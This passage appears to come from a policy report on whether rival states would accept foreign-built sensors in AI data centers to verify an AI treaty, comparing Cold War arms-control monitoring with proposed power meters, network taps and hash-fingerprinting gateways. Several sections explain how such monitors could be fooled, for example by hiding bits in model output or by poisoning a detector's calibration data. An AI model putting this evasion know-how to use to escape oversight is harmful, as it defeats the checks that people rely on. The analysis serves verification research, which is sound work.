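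The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the fence and check large vehicles as they left, but could not enter the plant. The American side pressed hardest for this arrangement, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. But the Soviet negotiators proposed that inspectors at Votkinsk use approved sensors and imaging devices.

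The United States assembled no missile that could be confused with a banned one, but for reciprocity it let Soviet monitors into a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. The monitors probably had little to discover there, though the site gave Moscow a matching right and some leverage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see it for themselves.

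The Americans set up their compound about 50 yards from the Soviet plant's main exit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They used 28 television cameras and an infrared system that measured passing vehicles. The Soviets in Utah used four cameras and a striped measuring pole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989). The Soviets also flew in their own monitoring building as four prefabricated modules, which American officials inspected at the airport.

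The treaty's inspection rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required both sides to be satisfied that imported equipment "cannot perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". A host could impound a device for having an extra capability, without proving bad intent. Hosts also relied on random selection, partial dismantling and guarded custody of some instruments.

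The two governments signed more detailed rules in December 1989. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* lists the equipment for each site, including the models of computers and cables. Before a shipment, the inspecting side had to tell the host what was in each container and where it would install each major item. It also had to hand over the operating manuals. The host could watch the installation, testing and operation. Any device found at any point to be capable of something unconnected with the treaty had to leave the country.

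The rules also limited changes after installation, which were one of the main worries about Kaspersky's software. The inspecting side could replace a broken part only if both governments agreed that the new part had a similar purpose and characteristics. Inspectors patrolling the fences had to use radios that could physically operate only on the agreed frequency.

The agreement also limited the resolution of some instruments, which a host has good reason to want. The American X-ray scanner had a nominal resolution of 7.2 millimeters. The Soviets agreed to do without a scanner at Magna and looked inside opened vehicles instead. If they changed their minds, their scanner's resolution could be no better than 10 millimeters.

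After the first year, the Los Angeles Times reported that neither side had caught the other's inspectors doing anything illegal. Secretary of State James Baker told Congress he was satisfied there had been no violations. Both judgments came early, and the administration wanted support for a larger treaty on strategic weapons. American officials also spoke openly about the discomfort of having Soviet inspectors in Utah and the cost of protecting secrets from them.

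### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The scanner, CargoScan, was the most intrusive instrument at either plant. It was meant to show whether a canister held an SS-25 or a hidden SS-20. The treaty allowed it to view only a "slice" of the missile. A more powerful or wider scan could have revealed details of the rocket motor, perhaps even the composition of its fuel.

Soviet officials therefore asked for extensive test results and technical documents. American officials privately called these requests reasonable. The Soviets had to approve the documents, equipment and operating procedures before scanning could start, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans installed the last major part, the X-ray source, in January 1990 and declared the machine ready.

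According to the inspection agency's account, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected in late February to how the machine stored data on magnetic tape and to its operating and safety procedures. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander asked to scan it, the Soviets refused, and both sides agreed to keep the car in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked.

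On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were moving the railcar out and that more would follow without scans. The Americans photographed the first car and had its canister opened to see the missile inside. Two more cars left that day after only manual checks. Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk for five days. They agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet objections without reducing the scanner's capability below what the treaty allowed, and it was in use by the end of March. The Soviets had essentially wanted to ensure that the machine photographed no more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). The Moscow Times' later account, *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, describes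 the episode as a rare low point in an otherwise cooperative arrangement.

Much of this history comes from the American inspection agency, which had an interest in presenting its scanner as compliant. But even by its account, the Soviet Union accepted a powerful American X-ray machine beside a plant that made some of its most modern missiles, after 21 months of preparation and argument. The treaty kept working during that time because inspectors had a cruder method, which was to open up to eight canisters a year and look inside. An AI treaty that depended entirely on a new sensor would have no fallback while engineers argued about the sensor's memory.

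The two countries kept portal monitoring in the 1991 START treaty on strategic weapons. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the permitted equipment. The American monitors left Votkinsk when START expired in December 2009. Reciprocity had helped get the monitors admitted, but Russia objected that by then only its own plant was under watch. Partly for that reason, the successor treaty, New START, had no permanent monitoring at missile plants.

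### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed over how to verify the size of an explosion. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how they addressed this by trying the competing methods on two real explosions, one in Nevada and one at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Each side measured both explosions.

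The Americans favored a system called CORRTEX, developed at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. After the explosion, a shock wave moves through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. The system keeps sending electrical pulses down the cable, and each pulse reflects off the crushed end. The time each echo takes to return gives the remaining length of cable, and the proposed location checks for exported chips use the same arithmetic. The recorded times and lengths show how fast the shock wave is moving, and a larger explosion drives a faster wave through the same rock.

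One shipment of the equipment to the Soviet Union weighed 130,000 pounds, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that in June 1988 the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site and Soviet scientists were in Nevada, where six of them had been present for three American tests earlier that year. The joint tests took place on 17 August in Nevada and 14 September in Kazakhstan.

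In a statement on the day of the second test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was hardly neutral, since the same statement urged the Soviets to accept CORRTEX for routine use. The experiment helped settle the dispute. The two sides agreed on verification rules, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The new rules also let the testing side fit devices to the other side's cables to block signals that might reveal a weapon's design.

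This is close to the case of a sensor from a rival's state laboratory, which the first premise suggests a host should reject. Soviet officials let the instrument in knowing that American weapons designers had built it. But they had some safeguards that a data center would lack. The explosion destroyed the cable, the foreign technicians went home afterwards, and the host could presumably pick a bomb whose design it did not mind putting at some risk.

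### Trade embargoes and a bugged embassy

Neither government trusted the other's technology at the time. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of computers, machine tools and other sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. On 23 August 1988, six days after the joint test in Nevada, Reagan signed a trade act that barred the Japanese company Toshiba Machine from American government contracts and the American market for three years, as punishment for selling the Soviets equipment that could shape submarine propellers.

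These measures kept Western technology out of Soviet hands, so they resemble today's controls on chip exports more than the exclusion of Huawei. The American embassy in Moscow is a better parallel for vendor exclusion. In 1984 the National Security Agency found Soviet listening devices inside the embassy's electric typewriters. The following year the United States stopped construction of a new embassy building because Soviet workers had built more devices into its structure. In October 1988 Reagan recommended tearing the building down.

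That same month, Soviet inspectors in Utah began working from the prefabricated building their government had flown in. American inspectors were preparing to live in dormitories Soviet engineers were building for them at Votkinsk. So the United States refused to use one Soviet-built structure but agreed to use others, even though it had far better evidence of Soviet tampering than it has published about Huawei.

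The difference lay in what each building contained. An embassy handles diplomatic secrets, which a hidden microphone could pick up. The monitoring building in Utah stood outside the fence of a rocket motor plant, and an eavesdropper in the Votkinsk dormitories would mostly have heard the inspectors' everyday conversation. The embargoes and the embassy show that a government can distrust a rival's technology in general and still accept particular pieces of it, but not that it will accept them close to its secrets.

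### Three inspections or seven

The two countries had failed at a similar task 25 years earlier, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks.

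The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections, and neither three nor seven came from a technical calculation. Daley describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections would reassure Washington but could also help it spy, because a team looking for evidence of a test might come across many other secrets on the way.

Instruments caused less disagreement than visiting inspectors. In December 1962 Khrushchev had also offered to have three automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, though Washington wanted more. A sealed seismometer in a known place records only ground motion, whereas a foreign team can look around. This difference favors fixed sensors in an AI treaty, provided that what they measure is as limited as what a seismometer measures.

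Soviet leaders had balked at seven short visits a year, but in 1988 they let dozens of Americans work at their test site for months. Gorbachev wanted arms agreements and was willing to open military sites to get them. Seismic detection had also improved by then, but that does not explain the change. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly finds that settling later disputes often depended on politics rather than technology, and above all on the parties' commitment to arms control as a way of meeting their security needs. A state's policy toward foreign equipment is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a treaty that its leader badly wanted.

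### The cameras at Karaj

A host can also remove instruments it has already accepted. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had four cameras in the workshop. The attack destroyed one and badly damaged another, and Iran removed all four.

In September Iran agreed to let the agency service its equipment around the country, but then kept inspectors out of Karaj, saying the site was under investigation. Iranian officials later said they were examining whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras, but published no evidence of this.

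The IAEA categorically rejected the idea. In December its director general, Rafael Grossi, brought one of the cameras to a press conference in Vienna to explain how it worked. The cameras were sealed and stored their pictures internally, so they could not transmit images. Iran had not produced the recordings from the destroyed camera, and the agency wanted to know what had happened to them.

On 15 December 2021 Iran and the agency agreed on terms for replacing the cameras. The agency would give Iran a sample camera and technical information, and Iranian security and judicial officials would examine them with inspectors present. The agency could then install new cameras before the end of the year. Iran would keep the recordings in the country, and the agency would see them only if Iran and the other parties revived the 2015 nuclear deal.

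Although these terms were generous to the host, they did not last. Iran moved the work to another site within weeks, and the agency moved its cameras there. In June 2022, after criticism from the agency's board, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment across its nuclear program.

Many Western officials suspected that Iran was using the sabotage claim as an excuse to make centrifuge parts unobserved. They may have been right, but Iran also had reason to be afraid, because somebody had just attacked the workshop. Either way, the agency had no continuous record of the workshop for about six months. The accusation worked because nobody could quickly disprove it, and a host that wanted to hide AI work could make a similar one after any fire, leak or power failure in a data center.

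The episode also involved two risks that vendor bans tend to treat as one. A camera that cannot transmit will not guide an attacker in real time, but its recordings may still show where the machines stand and how staff move among them. Iran addressed the second risk by demanding to keep the recordings, which meant that the agency could not look at the evidence it was collecting.

### What the United States and China host today

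Neither the United States nor China now has anything like the Votkinsk compound on its territory, but both host monitoring equipment from international bodies. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for a worldwide network whose stations include 80 that test the air for radioactive particles. Other stations detect ground vibrations and low-frequency sound, and all of them send their data to an international center. China has 11 of the planned stations and a laboratory, and the United States has more than 30. Both countries cooperate with the network although they have signed but not ratified the treaty, which has never come into force.

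The test ban stations are weak evidence that states would accept foreign-built sensors in their AI data centers. Chinese institutions run the stations in China, and American institutions run most of those in the United States. The stations also detect explosions that could be thousands of kilometers away, and they reveal very little about the host's laboratories.

The IAEA's equipment is a closer precedent. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China do not have to accept the agency's inspections of their civilian programs, but both have volunteered some sites. The agency has monitored surplus weapons plutonium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in China's Shaanxi province. Each government decides which sites the agency may choose from and can leave out or withdraw any that matter to national security. An AI treaty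 on those terms would cover only the data centers that the host government was willing to have inspected.

China has never been a party to inspections like those under the INF and START treaties, so there is no direct record of how it would treat a rival's monitors. The nearest case is a program in the 1990s in which American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together. In 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but the program collapsed the following year, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The Soviet precedents show that rival states can admit each other's instruments, but they are weaker evidence that the United States and China would.

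### From the factory gate to the machine hall

Most of the instruments that rivals accepted stood at the edge of a sensitive site or measured a single physical quantity. Some of the proposed AI sensors are similar, but others have no precedent in the arms treaties described here.

| Instrument | Position | What it records | Could it interfere with the host's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras at Votkinsk and Magna | Outside the plant | Vehicles leaving | No |
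| CargoScan | Outside the plant | Dimensions of part of a missile | It could delay shipments |
| CORRTEX cable | In the rock near the bomb | Speed of a shock wave | Hardly |
| Cameras at Karaj | Inside the workshop | Activity in view | No |
| Clamp-on power sensor | Building's electricity supply | Power use over time | No |
| Network tap | On links between machines | Samples of code and data | Yes, in some designs |
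| FlexHEG processor | Beside each AI chip | Chip operations | Yes, by design |

Some instruments got further inside than the INF monitors. From 1999, Russia let the United States install sensors on pipes inside the plants where it diluted uranium from dismantled warheads to sell as fuel for American power stations. The sensors measured the uranium's flow and enrichment. Russia had a strong reason to agree because the sales brought in billions of dollars. So a state may accept a foreign sensor inside a sensitive building if the sensor measures only agreed properties of the material and the state gets something valuable in return.

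A network tap does not fit that description, because a rival might learn from its logs how to build a better model. The Americans could not have used the pipe sensors' readings to improve the design of an enrichment plant. A FlexHEG processor could reveal even more than a tap, since Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might save snapshots of a chip's memory. Equivalent access at Votkinsk would have put an American engineer beside the assembly line with a copy of the blueprints, but the treaty did not allow inspectors inside the plant.

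Gate monitoring is also easier for missiles than for AI models. Inspectors at Votkinsk could let any railcar shorter than 14 meters pass, because the missile they were looking for would not fit inside. A model's weights can leave on a pocket-sized drive or over a cable, or the model can be run without leaving the building. Gate monitors at a data center could count the servers going in and out, but could not tell what the servers were computing.

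Votkinsk does resemble a data center in one respect, because the plant's permitted work looked very much like forbidden work. Negotiators found a 20-centimeter difference that separated the two while revealing little else, and an AI treaty would need something similar. Scher and Thiergart suggest one candidate, a limit on the connections between groups of chips. Engineers might link 128 chips to each other with fast connections but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model. Inspectors would check the cabling without reading any code. The limit would also constrain legitimate work, and it would not catch harmful uses that need only a few chips.

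Even narrow readings may reveal more than the host expects. Daley points out that a rival could combine data on power use and chip outages with satellite images and hiring records to work out when a laboratory trains its models, and that better AI could later extract more from old data. Soviet officials seem to have had a similar worry about CargoScan's magnetic tapes, since future analysts could re-examine the stored X-rays. A data center's power trace differs from those X-rays because it adds new information every day, whereas a missile's dimensions don't change during its service life.

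The INF treaty also clearly benefited both sides. It removed 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, and each government could count what the other had destroyed. Daley doubts that an AI agreement would be as balanced if one side believed that a lead in the technology could become permanent. The side that was ahead would have little reason to accept the monitoring its rival wanted, whoever built the sensors.

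## Which sensors a host could accept, and who would build them

Engineers could design some of the proposed AI sensors to measure as little as most arms treaty instruments do. But each feature they remove to reassure the host also makes the sensor less useful to the inspecting state, and the loss is greater for sensors that collect more information.

### Six devices against five objections

The table applies the five main objections behind the vendor bans to six devices, assuming the inspecting state builds each one. "Failed inspection" means no inspection could prove the device safe. The entries are inferences from the bans, not any government's stated position.

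| Device | Maker's government | Outbound data | Remote change | Position | Failed inspection | Does a design change answer the objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's power supply | Applies, but little to exploit | Slight | Avoidable | No objection to a clamp | Slight | Yes |
| Camera | Applies | Pictures of the hall | Avoidable | Inside the hall | Partly applies | Mostly, with its own wiring and a view of doors only |
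| Seal | Applies, but almost nothing to exploit | None | None | Touches the cabinet | Slight | Yes, if it has no electronics |
| Rack sensor | Applies | Serious if detailed readings leave | Avoidable in the probe, not in the analysis | Near the chips | Partly applies | Partly |
| Network tap | Applies | Severe | Hard to avoid | On the data itself | Applies | Partly on the site's outside link; hardly at all between chips |
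| Trusted computer that analyzes the data | Applies | Severe unless the host controls the exits | Unavoidable | Away from the chips, but holds their secrets | Applies | Partly |

A host that judges a device by what it can do, rather than by who made it, would probably accept the meter and the seal. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used metal seals with unique scratches on the inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches beforehand and check them against the photograph when they collect the seal. The seals contain nothing that a hostile government could switch on, but inspectors learn about a break-in only at their next visit.

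The table leaves out the FlexHEG processor because its purpose is to control the chip. Without that function, the processor would still record the chip's operations, so the host would object to it as it would to a tap.

### Design answers and what each one costs

A sensor on an ordinary network cable can receive as well as send, so anyone who can reach it can try to reprogram it or activate a hidden function. A one-way link physically prevents this by connecting the sensor to a recorder through an optical fiber, with a light source only at the sensor's end and a light detector only at the recorder's end. No command can travel back along the fiber, whatever software either device runs. But the inspecting state also cannot ask the sensor to resend a lost reading or send it a random number to sign, which is a common way to show that a report is fresh and not a replay. The sensor can number its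 reports and send each one several times, but a closer check requires a visit.

A one-way link doesn't limit what the sensor sends out, so the host also needs a cap on the volume of data and the right to read all of it. Baker and colleagues would let the host restrict both the quantity and the contents. A meter that sends one report an hour, made up of a 16-bit reading and a 512-bit signature, sends 12,672 bits a day. Even if a hostile maker could use every bit to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, that would take about 1.7 million years. The same cap would not protect an encryption key, because a 256-bit key would fit inside a single report. The host therefore has to keep the sensor away from anything that handles keys. The readings should also be coarse, because the last digits of an honest meter's readings vary at random, and a hostile meter could hide a message in them.

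A cap on a sensor's output reduces the detail the inspecting state receives. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected hidden training with a probe that took 199,808 readings a second, each of 16 bits, or about 35 gigabytes a day for one chip. A host that capped the output would not let such a recording leave, so someone would have to analyze it on the host's territory.

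Permanently fixed software removes the fear of a hostile update, but it also makes mistakes permanent. It is a poor fit for a detector that has to recognize the host's normal work. When Kimpson left out recordings of prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, his detector raised an alarm on all prefill. A host that changed its models or services would soon set off a detector that nobody could update. Engineers could instead put a fixed probe in the machine hall and run the analysis, which could still be updated, on a separate computer. The objection to updates would then apply only to that computer, which is easier to guard.

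A host cannot easily confirm that a sensor has no radio, because any wire can act as an antenna. The host could open sample units, enclose the rest in grounded metal to block radio signals, and run them on batteries so that they cannot signal along the mains. Without a live connection, the inspecting state would learn of violations late. If inspectors collected a memory card once a month, they might find evidence of a training run only after it had finished.

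A tap on an optical link can combine a passive splitter with an isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, so that the tap cannot inject traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, though, the inspecting state sees nothing useful. To address this, the host could save the encryption keys and later use them at a guarded site to decrypt the recordings that inspectors want to check. The inspecting state would then rely on the host to keep the keys, though a missing key would itself be suspicious.

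The last design option is to analyze the data at a site both sides control. Baker and colleagues describe one room inside another, which lets each side control what it worries about most. The inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the computers in the inner room. The host guards the outer room, where it blocks wires and radio signals, checks what the operators carry out and supervises what appears on their screens.

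The inspecting state would still have to choose which chips to use to repeat the host's calculations. The host's own type of chip would be easiest, but if the host's country designed it, a hidden function might make a false declaration pass the test. Instead, the host could convert its code to run on the inspecting state's chips, or the inspecting state could imitate the host's chip in software, though one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation takes around 10,000 times as much computing. This risk will be harder to avoid as Chinese data centers move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

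### A tap that sends out only fingerprints

Most taps would give a rival access to code and training data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap on the link between a data center and the outside world that gives the inspecting state only hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a block of data. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but no one can in practice recover the data from the hash or find different data that gives the same hash.

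Their scheme works in four steps:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway, which overwrites the parts of each message's address label that could carry a hidden signal. It sends messages on at fixed times, so that their timing carries as little as possible.
2. A processor computes hashes of the contents and sends them to the inspecting state along a fiber. A passive splitter gives the host a copy, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left.
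3. The host stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The host brings the matching data to a guarded facility, where computers check it against the hash and the declared work.

Some of the overwritten parts must be random for security reasons, and whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.

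If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the inspecting state checks $k$ of them at random, the chance that it catches at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With one false record in every 1,000, a check of 3,200 records succeeds about 96% of the time, however much traffic the site handles.

This design offers a partial way around the third premise, that inspection can't remove the danger. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 study from Oxford that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture good enough against a highly capable adversary. For example, an adversary could alter the impurities in the silicon, which may leave the circuit looking normal in photographs. With the gateway, the two sides don't need to trust the same processor, because each can check what the other's parts send out. This works well for hashes because each block of data has only one correct hash,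 whereas readings from two untampered power meters will always differ slightly.

The traffic passes through the gateway, so a fault or a hidden timer could cut the data center off from its customers. Australia feared this kind of shutdown from 5G suppliers. The host would probably want to build the gateway itself or keep a way around it, but a bypass would defeat the gateway's purpose for the inspecting state.

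The inspecting state's larger problem is that AI models don't give exactly repeatable answers, so a host could hide messages in the small variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word fragment a model produces at each step. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is their worst case, and they think more repeatable calculations could close most of this channel. But the gateway could not detect a hidden training run whose results never left the building.

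### Who builds the device

If a Chinese laboratory builds the power meter for an American data center, American engineers will worry about what the meter might do to the site. If the American company builds it instead, Beijing will worry that the meter reports too little, a concern the US Commerce Department had about Nuctech's scanners. Changing the builder shifts the distrust to the other side without reducing it much.

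| Builder | What the host fears | What the inspecting state fears | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting state | Spying and sabotage | Tampering after installation | Host opens random samples and caps the output |
| Host, to a shared design | Little | False readings | Inspecting state opens random samples |
| Both jointly | A flaw that the rival slipped in | The same | Each side watches the design and the factory |
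| Third country | A builder secretly working for the rival | The same | Both sides inspect |
| Both in parallel | The rival's device is still on site | Tampering with its own device | Compare the readings and test disagreements |

A meter built by the host would avoid American legal barriers to Chinese components and fit China's preference for domestic suppliers. Binary equivalence could confirm which software the meter runs, but not who holds the secret key that signs its reports. A host that makes the meter could keep a copy of the key and use it to sign false readings. The inspecting state would want to load the key itself or supply a sealed part to hold it, though a sealed part would bring a small piece of foreign hardware back into the building. Opening random samples would also help little at a site with only two meters, where a single rigged one could hide a great deal.

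Baker and colleagues favor open, simple designs that both sides examine and use, and perhaps develop together. One benefit of a shared design is that a government that plants a flaw in it also installs the flaw in its own data centers. That government would know where the flaw was, though, and could secretly protect itself. A flaw that neither side knew about would leave both open to attack by anyone else who found it.

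A third country could build the sensors as a compromise, but its neutrality may be hard to establish. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and had rigged the machines to read the messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. Chinese officials probably remember the case, and the United States would have its own reason to refuse third-country sensors if it treats monitoring equipment as it treats foreign inverters.

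Each side could also install its own meter on the same cable, much as American and Soviet scientists each measured the same nuclear explosions in 1988. The inspecting state would trust its own reading, and the host could use its own to rebut a false accusation. If the readings disagreed, the parties could switch on a bank of heaters of known power and see which meter's reading rose by the right amount. This would settle arguments about accuracy but would not prevent spying, so the host would still want the foreign meter to be a clamp-on model with a limit on its data and no radio.

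The best builder therefore probably depends on the device. A passive seal or clamp poses so little risk to the host that the inspecting state might as well build it. A complicated device is easier to accept if each side builds different parts and monitors the other's parts, as with the gateway. For the trusted computer, control of the room it sits in matters more than who built it.

### What engineers have built

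Power sensors are the furthest along. Kimpson clamped a coil around a cable feeding a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He built a detector from recordings of declared work only (answering prompts and sitting idle), so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. During a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among users' requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

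This setup could appeal to a host because the probe cannot touch the chip's software. But someone must first record the declared work on the host's own chips, which is more intrusive. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then completely missed the best-hidden kind of training, and its behavior on declared work did not reveal the failure. An inspecting state would have to watch the recording closely enough to know that no training was running, which might require access to the host's code.

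The alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's detector reacted to scientific calculations just as it did to training, so inspectors would have to investigate, and each investigation would be another intrusion. The test covered one chip and a small model, and it left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors, a diluted form of lightweight fine-tuning that cut one detection rate to 43%.

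The evidence that a power meter could detect AI training at a whole site comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular pattern in power draw that training produces by repeating the same step. Answering many different users doesn't produce this pattern. Their simulated meter took 20 readings a second, while a cautious host would prefer to provide only an hourly total. Power supplies and batteries between the chips and the meter could also make the pattern harder to detect.

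*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines how much hidden computing a power reading can rule out. According to Kimpson, it can rule out much more once the inspecting state can re-run the declared work, which would require something like the trusted computer. The power sensor, the easiest device for a host to accept, is therefore much more useful alongside the trusted computer, one of the hardest to accept.

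Nobody has yet demonstrated the fingerprinting gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 billion. They note that earlier researchers built message-rewriting devices that ran at 100 billion bits a second, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

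Researchers have started to agree on an overall plan. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's account of a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, describes it. The host declares its computing work, and the inspecting state checks the declaration with devices added to existing data centers and a guarded cluster of computers. The plan is meant to work without either side trusting the other's chips. Cankaya described the demonstrations as still at an early stage, and the participants found that network taps might conflict with the strictest security standards, which call for encrypted traffic inside the building. They also found almost no researchers in mainland China working on treaty verification. That would make joint or parallel construction harder, because China would need its own specialists to examine a design made mostly by Western researchers.

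### How feasible researchers think it is

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check each other with confidence, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until those methods improve substantially. They see more immediate promise in whistleblower programs and staff interviews. Neither requires foreign hardware in the data center, though a host that feared spies might object to them just as much.

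The most detailed optimistic case is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers could train large models across many small data centers and that intelligence agencies and armed forces would use AI for secret work. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose devices in the data centers with a separate data center, verified by both sides, where computers would run the checks without revealing secrets.

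Scher and Thiergart expect less from the technology in the short run. They call computing that both sides trust "a tall order" and say most of the methods they studied need years of research. But they think physical access can often make up for missing technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. If they are right, a ban on a rival's hardware would matter less, because the host could let in people with simple instruments. But foreign inspectors can notice more than a fixed sensor does, which was part of the problem with test ban inspections in 1963.

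These estimates concern what states could do if they wanted to. The workshop participants disagreed on whether working devices would change leaders' minds. Some thought verification would remove the most common excuse for racing ahead. JD Vance, the US vice president, gave a version of that excuse in a 2025 interview, saying he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might not. Other participants thought that governments currently see more to gain than to lose from moving fast, and that better sensors alone would not change this.

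Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, is more pessimistic about relations between the US and China. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said the limited results of their September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently bear. He was talking about a dialogue and an incident hotline, not sensors, but if those are near the limit, a rival's sensors inside a data center seem well beyond it.

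### What Washington and Beijing have said since September 2026

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The passages of the two announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention verification or monitoring.

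In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but not whether a particular model had passed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over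 AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that phrase does not appear in the remarks Global Times attributes to Xi.

The most specific commitment comes from Bessent's account of the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

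None of these steps needs a foreign-built sensor. The incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own accidents, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report to them. The military commitment would be very hard to check with the devices in the table, because a meter or a tap in a data center can't show who approved a strike. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, it will be possible to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. Public statements therefore give little evidence of how either government would respond to a proposal for treaty sensors, though the two may have discussed verification in private.
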